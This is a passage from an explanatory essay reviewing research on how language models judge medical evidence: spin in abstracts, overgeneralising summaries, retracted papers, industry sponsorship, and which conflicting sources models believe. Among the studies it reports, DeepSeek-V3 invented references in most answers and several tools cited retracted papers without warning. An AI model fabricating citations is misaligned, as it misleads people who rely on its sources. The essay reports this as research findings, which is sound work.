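Yun and colleagues then tried prompts designed to reduce the effect. When they told the models whether each abstract contained spin, and that spun content deserved more scepticism, the average gap in the cancer set fell from 3.38 to 1.94. More than half of the gap remained, so the models didn't adjust enough even when they didn't have to detect the spin themselves. When the prompt used each model's own detection answer instead of the correct one, the gap was 2.59. The most effective prompt asked for both the detection and the rating in one response. The gap then averaged 1.14, and was 0.87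 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Oddly, this prompt worked better than giving the models the correct answer. It also worked regardless of how well a model could detect spin. A model that can't tell the two versions apart can't be correcting only the spun one, so it may have become more sceptical of everything. Pushing all the scores toward zero would also shrink the gap between them. Yun and colleagues print one set of scores that partly fits this explanation. GPT-4o Mini's ratings fell from 7 to 4 for the spun version and from 3 to 2 for the neutral one. AlpaCare 7B overcorrected and rated the neutral versions 1.29 points higher than the spun ones.

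The experiment can't show whether the models' judgement improved, because none of the 30 trials had a significant main result. A model that rated every treatment zero would have had no gap. A better test would include trials in which the treatment worked and check that those ratings stay high with the prompt. The prompts were also less effective on the 150 additional abstracts. The correct label reduced the gap from 1.99 to 1.05, but the models' own labels made no difference (2.00), and the combined prompt helped less than it had with the cancer abstracts.

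### Reading only the conclusion

Spin occurs most often in the conclusion of an abstract, so Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) looked for it indirectly in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*. They sampled 250 cancer trials from seven leading medical journals. Each trial had two groups and one primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance. Two researchers established that 146 trials had met their endpoint and 104 had not. Three OpenAI models then judged whether each trial had met its endpoint, first from the conclusion alone and then with more of the abstract. If a model wrongly judged from the conclusion that a trial had met its endpoint, but judged correctly from the whole abstract, the conclusion was probably misleading.

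The strongest model, o1 from December 2024, judged 92% of the trials correctly from the conclusion alone and 97% from the title and full abstract. The added text also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 87% to 93% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 87% to 90%. The test never used full papers, so it couldn't detect spin that runs through an entire abstract.

The model o1 made this error on ten failed trials. Six of their conclusions left out the primary endpoint, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one mixed the primary endpoint with secondary ones without saying which was which. The other two stated plainly which treatment did better, so they were not spin, but nothing in o1's input identified that treatment as the comparison. The researchers also examined ten failed trials that o1 had classified correctly, and only one of those trials' conclusions left out the overall result for the primary endpoint.

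These results look much better than those of Yun and colleagues, but the question was easier because the prompt defined a positive trial as one that met its primary endpoint. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a treatment works gives it no such definition. The study does show a risk for search tools that pass short extracts to a model, since the conclusion alone misled even o1 about roughly one in ten failed trials.

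### Summaries that broaden the claim

A summary can also mislead by making a result sound more general than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on who the result applies to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group but left out the doses, the duration and the placebo.

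Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many more of the models' summaries contained one. For the last column, the prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +14 | +26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +20 | not tested |
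| ChatGPT-4.5 | +21 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +30 | +36 |
| Llama 2 70B | +31 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |

Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, so these figures are not error rates. Some of the changes look harmless. In one example they list, the original said coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats, and the summary said it "does not significantly increase" them. This is a null result, so the measure counts claims that are broader even if they are no more optimistic. Losing details such as the dose, duration and comparison group may do more harm, because readers need them to decide how much to discount the result.

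Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this may resemble how people told not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test the idea. The instruction also didn't specify what kind of inaccuracy to avoid, whereas the more successful prompts for spin described the problem and included instructions for responding to it. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers build in an instruction to report results in the past tense. That instruction is specific, but a summary could follow it and still omit the dose. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

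The researchers also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with the experts who summarise articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. On the same 100 articles, the models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were almost five times the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. Press officers might have done worse than these experts, so the result doesn't show that models overgeneralise more than people in general.

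### Retracted papers

A journal that retracts a paper withdraws it from the scientific record, often because of serious errors or misconduct. Detecting spin takes judgement, but software can look up a retraction in a public database. A model that answers from memory must have learned about the retraction in training. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Mike Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini, according to Chauhan) evaluate 217 articles, 30 times each. All the articles had been retracted or were the subject of published concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns.

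The model might have been able to identify the retracted articles without mentioning the retractions, so Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked directly. He gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide attention online. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three identified 14 of the same articles, where chance would predict fewer than one, so the answers weren't random guesses. But the reasons they gave for the retractions were often wrong.

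The three models almost never called a valid article retracted. Given titles and abstracts from a comparison set of about 34,000 other articles, they made 28 false claims of retraction in nearly 49,000 usable answers. Overall, a "yes" was about 260 times as likely for a retracted article as for a valid one, which is about 24 decibans of evidence. A "no" was worth less than one deciban in the other direction, so it is almost no evidence that an article is valid. Even a "yes" needs checking, because retractions are rare. Only 3 articles in the comparison set turned out to be retracted, and at that rate about 40 claims of retraction would be false for every true one.

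The models couldn't have identified the retracted articles from their flaws either. Thelwall asked whether the articles in the comparison set contained "clear errors" in their methods, and the models answered yes for 58% to nearly 100% of them, depending on the model and journal. He checked 30 articles and found only two plausible cases.

Models do better when they can search, but they still often fail to warn that an article has been retracted. *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) took 93 retracted stem-cell articles and asked models which study had reached each one's conclusion. The right answer was to name the retracted article and warn that it had been retracted. ChatGPT-4o used retracted articles in 74 answers and noted the retraction in 46, leaving 38% without a warning. Grok 3 used them in 69 and noted it in 32, leaving 54% without one. DeepSeek-V3 used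 only one retracted article, but this was not a sign of reliability, because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. For each article, they asked every tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the retracted article, state whether it had been retracted, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles, Claude for 7, ChatGPT 4 and Gemini for 6 each, Perplexity for 5, and Microsoft Copilot for 4. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any article. The researchers suggest that such tools may rely on databases that are not updated often enough.

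The requests for an overview and for relevant articles are closest to ordinary use because they don't hint at a retraction. When given these requests, the tools presented retracted articles without a warning in as few as 2 of 15 cases (Copilot) and as many as 8 of 15 (SciSpace). The ranking of the tools could easily change with so few articles. A tool could also avoid this error by failing to find the article.

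Results for the same tool can differ sharply between tests. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked several AI research assistants questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit referenced 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA 17. Tay ran a different test in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, turning the title of one well-publicised retracted paper into a question. In that test Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction, as did Elicit's paper search and several deep research tools. A search is more likely to turn up a retraction that many people have written about. Tay also points to PDFs that users upload, since a file saved before the retraction won't contain a notice of it.

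Chauhan proposes a score that subtracts the share of a tool's supporting citations that are to retracted papers and carry no warning. Unlike a count of all the retracted papers a tool cites, this score doesn't penalise the tool when it warns the reader.

The problem still occurred in October 2026, when McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). ChatGPT named one paper as "the most directly relevant" and described it as peer-reviewed, but didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. One case can't establish an error rate, but the retraction was more than nine years old, so it can't have been too recent for the model's training data.

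## Do models take account of who paid for a study?

A paper can favour the company that paid for it even if its wording is fair and nobody has retracted it. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues measured this in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funders. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

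The flaws that reviewers usually look for don't explain the difference in results. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how the two groups of studies randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Industry studies had a low risk of bias from blinding 1.25 times as often as the others. A model that rated every trial perfectly on these items would therefore rate industry trials slightly higher than the rest, and would not detect that their results tend to favour the sponsor.

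Ioannidis's *u*, the proportion of would-be negative analyses that researchers turn into positive ones, gives a rough idea of the discount that a ratio of 1.27 could justify. Suppose trials with other funders are unbiased and have favourable results with probability *p*. If industry trials differ from them only through bias, then *p* + *u*(1 − *p*) = 1.27*p*, so

*u* = 0.27*p* / (1 − *p*)

The flu drug had a 20% chance of working, and 20% of unbiased trials of such drugs would be positive. That makes *u* about 0.07 and the discount 3.5 decibans. In a field where half of unbiased trials are positive, the same ratio gives a *u* of 0.27 and a discount of 7.6 decibans. A fixed penalty for industry funding would be wrong in at least one of these fields.

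Both figures depend on the assumption that bias accounts for the whole difference, but companies may also be better at picking drugs that work. If 27% of the drugs that companies tested worked, compared with 20% of the drugs that others tested, industry trials would be positive about 1.27 times as often as other trials even without any bias. The sponsor's name would then be weak evidence that the drug works.

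Trials that compare two companies' drugs help separate these explanations. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013) summarises the 2012 version of the Cochrane review, which compared such trials by sponsor. Results favoured the test drug 4.64 times as often when its own manufacturer was the sponsor as when the rival's manufacturer was (95% interval 2.08 to 10.32). Who pays for a trial can't change which drug is better, so this looks more like the sponsor's influence. However, the estimate is based on only two papers, and the companies may have chosen different pairs of drugs to compare.

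Some fields appear to be exceptions. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2026 review of hand surgery, found that 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded trials had a positive primary outcome, which was not a significant difference. But the ratio of 1.26 is almost the same as Cochrane's, so the review may just have had too few trials for the difference to be significant. Animal studies of statins are a better counterexample. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in the studies without industry sponsors. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others.

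### How a sponsor can shape a result

The manufacturer of the flu drug could improve its chances of a good result before enrolling any patients. It could compare the drug with a placebo instead of the best existing treatment, or with a rival drug at too low a dose. It could measure the amount of virus in the nose, which a drug may reduce without helping patients recover sooner. After the trial, it could choose the most flattering analysis, leave an unfavourable trial unpublished or put spin in the conclusion. Medical Xpress (2017) reported a similar list from Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, and her co-authors, ranging from how the question is framed to how the conclusion is worded.

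Several of these choices leave the trial's result accurate. If the new drug beats a low dose of its rival, a well-run trial will correctly show that, and a reviewer using RoB 2 can fairly rate the result as having a low risk of bias. The mistake is to conclude that the new drug beats a normal dose of its rival. Similarly, leaving one trial unpublished introduces no flaw into the published ones. This could explain at least part of what Lundh and colleagues found, since reviewers use the checklist to assess how well a trial answered its question, and the sponsor may have influenced the choice of question.

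A funding statement can help readers judge how much influence the sponsor had. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the reporting guideline for randomised trials, asks authors to name the funder and describe its role. In one of its examples, public and charitable funders had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. In another, the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme had a role in the design, data collection, analysis and writing. A model that registers only whether a company supported a trial would treat a company that donated pills the same as one that controlled the whole trial.

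Trial results seem to be related to the extent of industry funding. Among the 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both percentages are probably higher than for ordinary trials, because positive results tend to attract citations.

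A company can also influence a body of research without interfering in any study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes selective funding, in which companies support researchers whose work already suits the companies' interests. The researchers don't have to do anything improper. Funding helps them publish, publications help them win promotion, and their views gain prominence. Google, Facebook and Twitter, for instance, funded or facilitated research on labels that discourage users from sharing undesirable posts. A truthful statement that the funder had no role in a study wouldn't reveal this selection.

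### Should funding count as a risk of bias?

Bero has argued for years that reviewers should treat industry sponsorship as a factor that raises the risk of bias. She and her colleagues called for this in 2012, as Medical Xpress (2012) reported, and in 2017 she complained that no standard tool did so. The argument has some force because reviewers already mark trials down for other opportunities for bias without evidence that anyone exploited them. For example, they count it against a trial if investigators could have found out which treatment the next patient would get. A sponsor with a stake in the result also has an opportunity to distort it, often in ways that outsiders can't see.

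Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, found a difference in results between industry-sponsored and other reviews that risk-of-bias ratings didn't capture. They examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the 4 reviews with sweetener-industry sponsors had a high risk of bias, as did 20 of the 23 without industry sponsors. Yet 3 of the 4 industry-sponsored reviews had results favourable to sweeteners, compared with 1 of the 23 others. The size of this difference is very uncertain because only 4 reviews had industry sponsors (the interval for the risk ratio runs from 2.3 to 127).

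The commentary *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* takes the opposing view. It discusses a survey by Hughes and colleagues of randomised trials in three major medical journals, in which industry-funded trials were more likely to be blinded and to have results on ClinicalTrials.gov, but had smaller samples and more often used placebos and surrogate outcomes, such as the amount of virus in the nose. A reader can check all of these features directly, whereas an automatic penalty for industry funding would lower the ratings of rigorous and poor trials alike.

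Kesselheim and colleagues, who ran the experiment with internists mentioned earlier, warned that too much distrust could also do harm by keeping good results from changing practice. Their example, according to MM+M, a trade publication for medical marketing, was JUPITER, a large AstraZeneca trial of a new use for a widely prescribed class of drugs. Many readers of a leading journal thought the trial didn't justify a change in treatment, and a key reason they gave was its industry funding.

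The critics are right that funding alone shouldn't automatically lower a risk-of-bias rating, but Bero's side is also right that a reader who finishes the checklist and then ignores the sponsor will be too trusting on average. Cochrane accommodates both points by considering conflicts of interest separately from the rating. A model asked to rate a trial's risk of bias could reasonably give the same rating whoever paid. But if someone asks whether to take the drug, the model's answer should reflect the sponsor's choice of comparator and the possibility of unpublished trials.

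### How doctors respond to a funding statement

Doctors are a natural comparison for models, and Kesselheim's experiment is the best-known test of how doctors respond to a study's funding. In it, 269 internists read abstracts about invented drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. Each abstract said the study was funded by a drug company or by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, or didn't mention funding. The odds that a doctor would be more willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with industry funding as with NIH funding (odds ratio 0.52). Compared with no funding statement, industry funding gave odds ratios of 0.68 for willingness to prescribe, 0.71 for confidence in the results and 0.63 for the trial's perceived rigour.

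A trial's rigour affected willingness to prescribe more than its funder did. Relative to medium rigour, the odds ratio was 3.07 for high rigour and 0.64 for low, so moving from low to high multiplied the odds by 4.8. On a logarithmic scale that is 6.8 decibans, compared with 2.8 for the change from NIH to industry funding. Willingness to prescribe isn't the same as belief that a drug works, so these figures aren't weights of evidence, but they show the relative importance of the two factors.

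Two features of the experiment may have enlarged the effect of funding. Participants knew that the study was about funding disclosures, according to the NEJM blog post. The industry version of the abstracts also disclosed that the lead author had financial ties to the company, according to NEJM Clinician, so the abstracts differed in more than their funding source.

*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) avoided both problems. Its 354 French general practitioners didn't know that the researchers had altered the abstracts, and funding and author conflicts appeared in separate versions. The researchers took abstracts from 75 real trials, all industry-funded with a favourable conclusion, and replaced the names of the drugs and authors. Each doctor read one abstract and rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to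 10.

| Version of the abstract | Average confidence | Difference from no statement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No funding or conflict statement | 3.6 | – |
| Funder named | 3.8 | +0.2 (−0.6 to 1.0) |
| Funder and author conflicts named | 3.2 | −0.4 (−1.3 to 0.4) |

These results are compatible with Kesselheim's, though they seem to contradict them. Under a standard conversion, Kesselheim's odds ratio of 0.71 for confidence equals a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation, or 0.5 points on the French scale. Both of the French trial's intervals include a drop of that size. The version naming both funder and conflicts, which is closer to Kesselheim's industry abstracts, produced a drop of 0.4 points. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 1.3 points, so it was too small to reliably detect a drop of 0.5 points.

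Part of the explanation may be that when an abstract about a new drug doesn't mention funding, doctors already guess that the manufacturer paid, so naming the company tells them little. Kesselheim's comparison of industry funding with NIH funding avoids this problem, and it produced the larger effect.

The trial with Dutch psychiatrists found almost no effect of disclosure, but the 395 psychiatrists rated a negative outcome 0.81 points more credible than a positive one on a ten-point scale, according to *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*. They seem to have been warier of positive results in general than of industry funding. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect in economics. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, they surveyed economists and a representative sample of the US public, and a conflict of interest reduced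 trust in a paper's findings by 28% on average. The reduction varied widely between types of conflict, which included professional and ideological stakes as well as financial ones.

Human readers therefore don't provide a single standard for models to match. These experiments also couldn't show whether readers discounted by the right amount, because either the trials were invented or the researchers didn't know the treatments' true effects.

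### The missing test of language models

Whether language models take account of who paid for a study is unknown, even for older models. No one appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to show a model the same abstract twice, naming a manufacturer as the funder in one version and a public agency in the other, and compare its answers. Experiments on how models respond to a named source usually vary the source's prestige or type. Prestige doesn't show who paid for a study, because a famous journal can publish an industry trial.

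The closest evidence comes from sales. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) tested seven models from four providers on a company's customer records, asking questions such as whether a potential sale met the company's requirements. The records included assurances from the sales representative, who had an incentive to be optimistic. When these conflicted with the company's other records, the models believed the assurances 87% to 97% of the time. Larger models and models that reasoned explicitly did no better. Of 35 genuine failures, 32 involved such an assurance, so missing information was rarely the cause.

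A sponsor's favourable conclusion is like the representative's assurance, and a reader may be able to check either against other data. But a high error rate can't show that the models ignored the incentive. They might have trusted any confident statement equally, or trusted the representative slightly less than a neutral colleague and still reached the wrong answer. To tell which, a test would need to include the same assurance from someone with nothing to gain. A published trial also gives a model better reasons for belief than a sales note does, because the trial has a protocol, peer review and usually a control group.

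There are reasons to expect a model to give a funding statement either too little weight or too much. Its training data probably include many discussions of sponsorship bias, so it may well be able to explain the problem. But Yun and colleagues found that models could recognise spin and still be swayed by it. A model could also have learned to discount all industry-funded research, including trials whose results went against the sponsor's interests.

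A model given only abstracts will rarely have a funding statement to weigh. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues cite a 2012 study of high-impact journals in which fewer than 20% of abstracts of randomised trials named the funder. Even a model that weighed funding perfectly would need the full text or a separate record of who paid.

### Finding out who paid

Models are good at extracting that record, at least when the paper states it clearly. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* (DeBono, Amar and colleagues, 2025) applied a tool called InfluenceMapper to 2,046 studies that the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had included in its reviews of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer.

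The tool first extracts the parts of each paper that contain funding, acknowledgements and conflict statements. A version of GPT-4o mini that the developers fine-tuned on 7,861 annotated papers then lists every organisation and its relationships to the study and to each author. It distinguishes 12 kinds of relationship to a study, such as funding it or supplying data, and 28 kinds of relationship to an author. Two researchers checked every industry relationship the tool reported, and the table gives the percentage that were correct.

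| Reported relationship | Benzene | Cobalt | Aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry funded the study | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Author worked for industry or held a board or equity position | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Industry hired the author as a consultant | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Author received an industry research grant | 83% | 59% | 54% |

DeBono and colleagues did not test how many relationships the tool missed, so a tool that found only half of the industry-funded studies could still score 100% on these measures. The software that prepared the text also failed to extract an affiliation for about half of the authors, so the tool could overlook a company employee who declared no conflict. Even with those gaps, the researchers found 52 studies in which an author had an industry affiliation but disclosed no relationship with any organisation.

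DeBono and colleagues, rather than the model, decided which organisations counted as industry. They found that language models were poor at telling industry-funded bodies with vague names, such as the Benzene Health Research Consortium, from academic or government ones. They used a list of 189 keywords and searched online for names they didn't recognise. They identified 320 industry organisations, but another 1,492 had an uncertain connection to industry or couldn't be identified. Their estimate that industry funded 4% to 8% of the studies on each substance is therefore probably too low.

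A study of cancer trials in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* went further by matching authors' conflicts of interest to the company involved in the trial. According to *Under the influence?* (Chapman, 2025), Jiasheng Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse more than 2,000 trials from 2010 to 2025. *Large language model-assisted study examines conflicts of interest in clinical trials* (Trinoskey) reports that GPT-4o was 95% accurate against a selection of data that people had compiled by hand. Of the papers that involved a medical product, 72% had at least one author with a matching conflict. A warning label would therefore do little to help a reader choose between cancer trials, because most of them would carry it. It would be more useful to know what the company paid for and whether it controlled the analysis.

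People outside industry can also have a stake in a study's result. In Schachtman Law's *IARC’s Industry Sniffing Bots Are Coming for You*, a lawyer objects that tools like InfluenceMapper flag money from manufacturers but not from the litigation against them. A scientist whom plaintiffs' lawyers pay to testify that benzene caused a client's cancer also has an interest in what the research shows. The critic has an interest too, since a lawyer who contests scientific evidence in court may benefit when judges trust industry studies. The post calls opponents of industry-funded science "cranks" and "zealots". One of DeBono's co-authors, meanwhile, works at IARC, whose findings companies often dispute.

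The objection is sound whatever the lawyer's motives. DeBono and colleagues counted ties to trade associations, consulting firms and companies that make or use the substance as relationships that might bias a study, but not ties to law firms. They also counted expert testimony for defendants in benzene cases, even when the paper named no company, and they describe no similar rule for plaintiffs. This imbalance comes from the researchers' categories, not from the language model, which extracts every organisation that a paper discloses. Adding law firms would be easy, but it would help only where authors disclose who paid them.

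## Which sources do models believe when documents disagree?

When two documents contradict each other, researchers can see which sources change a model's choice between them. Several groups have tested government agencies, news outlets, social media users and authors of different nationalities as sources, though apparently not study funders. Most of these experiments use news stories or invented facts instead of medical trials.

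In an early experiment, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, on text from real web pages. Their paper, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used contested questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They searched Google for pages on each side and gave a model one passage arguing yes and one arguing no. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

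For every model except GPT-4, passages that closely matched the question won much more often. Wan and colleagues then edited the passages. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered it, although people use such features to judge credibility. The models were arguably right to ignore the references, since another language model had inserted them. Their response to the opening line is harder to defend, because the line contains no information that helps answer the question. The models saw no web addresses, so the experiment did not test the effect of the publisher.

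### Invented facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, January 2026) varied the source itself. It tested 13 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw two tables about a fictional person, building, event or similar subject. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which value was correct. The sources, also invented, were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

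The source preference for table A is the change in the model's answer when the sources appear:

Source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

P(A) is the probability a model gives to table A's answer, as a share of the total for both tables' answers. Suppose P(A) is 50% for a birth date when neither table has a source. If it rises to 62% when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of tables. They showed each pair in both orders because many models favour a table based on its position.

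All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspaper sources to both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

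The order was consistent, but some preferences were small. Gemma 3 4B preferred a government agency to no source by 29.6 points, but to a social media user by only 3.4. For that model, having any source mattered much more than which source it was.

The invented material isolates the effect of the source label. A model can't remember the birth date of someone who doesn't exist, and an invented newspaper has no track record or political leaning. The tables also remove differences in writing style. If the answers change systematically when the sources appear, the sources must be the reason.

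Because neither table is correct, the experiment can't show whether the models' order is a good one. The order seems sensible when a civil registry and a stranger online disagree about a birth date, but it could be wrong when a specialist disagrees with a local newspaper about the specialist's own field. In real conflicts, one claim is often less plausible than the other, and Schuster and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases.

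### Stated and actual preferences

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any tables. They compared the answers with the models' earlier choices in 195 cases (15 contrasts between sources for each of 13 models). In 139 cases the direct question produced a significantly stronger preference in the same direction, and in 38 it produced the opposite preference. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, favored younger people when choosing between tables but rated older people as more credible when asked. As with spin, a model's answer to a direct question poorly predicts what it does with a document.

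The models in this experiment had to choose an answer immediately. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) included models that reason before they answer, and these did much better than the models that don't. The researchers generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of real sources, and told the models to disregard untrustworthy ones. When Encyclopaedia Britannica and a fan fiction site gave different figures, Llama 3.3 70B failed to give Britannica's figure 33% of the time and GPT-4o 24% of the time. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini failed less than 3% of the time.

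But when the fan fiction was the only relevant document, o3 repeated its figure 99.8% of the time instead of saying that it didn't know. Its ability to pick the better of two sources would do little to protect a user whose search returns a single poor study.

### Repeating a weak source

Models can prefer a source near the bottom of the order to one at the top if the lower source's claim appears twice. Schuster and colleagues gave models one table from a government agency and a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways. The accompanying table shows how much each presentation changed the models' average preference.

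| Presentation of the social media claim | Change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

Two users who had each checked a fact would provide more evidence than one, but showing one user's table twice adds no evidence. The models responded almost as strongly to the duplicate as to the second user, and when both users' names appeared above a single table, the models still preferred the government. They were mostly responding to repeated text, not to the number of people who vouched for it. Models could make the same error when a search returns several reports of one trial.

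Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases didn't restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repetition. They showed two conflicting tables to a frozen copy of the model, the teacher. A second copy, the student, saw the same prompt with one table repeated, and training pushed its answer toward the teacher's. Another term in the training objective, weighted 0.2 against 0.8 for the first, kept the student close to the teacher on prompts without repetition, to preserve its source preferences.

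The training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. When an unsourced claim appeared twice and contradicted a government agency, training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the agency fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original size. Repetition outweighed that preference only before training. Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

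These results come from one small model and reflect both the training and a prompt to consider credibility, so the training alone doesn't explain them. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in this experiment. Real documents are harder to deduplicate because they rarely repeat each other word for word.

### Giving a fact-checker the outlet's record

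Real claims have correct answers, so researchers can use them to test whether information about a source makes a model more accurate. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, built the CONFACT dataset from claims that professional fact-checkers had judged true or false. They kept 611 claims for which GPT-4 judged that Google had returned both supporting and refuting pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Mehr News Agency reported this as true, while the BBC reported that Pogba had called it fake.

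The researchers then added information from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets for bias and factual reliability. They tried adding a description of each outlet to the model's prompt, removing pages from outlets with low ratings, and taking the ratings into account when ranking passages. The table shows the percentage of claims that each model judged correctly when it answered directly.

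| Use of the outlet's record | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Description in the prompt | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Low-rated outlets removed | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Rating counted in the ranking | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 |

The descriptions raised scores by about one to two points. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain for Llama 3.1 on F1, which here weights true and false claims equally, but in this like-for-like comparison its F1 rose by only 1.8 points. All these accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because 486 of the 611 claims were false and a program that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time.

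Using the ratings earlier in the process did not help and sometimes did harm. Ge and colleagues suggest that a reliable outlet may not have the most relevant passage, and that removing unreliable pages can take away context the model needs to recognise a false claim. Reducing a description to a single score also loses detail. A tool that ranked medical papers by journal prestige could fail for the same reasons.

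### The same text with a different author

In CONFACT, a source's record was relevant to whether its claim was true. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, Science Advances, November 2025) tested source labels that are much harder to justify relying on. In the study, o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, including vaccination, climate policy and the war in Ukraine. The four models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, first with no author named and then with various true or false attributions, producing 192,000 ratings.

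When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90%. When it attributed the statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed less. Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, dropped the most, by 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on international relations. If the study's eight themes count equally, the model's average drop on the other seven was about 3.6 points, so international relations accounts for much of the overall drop. On the war in Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more when the author was said to be Chinese.

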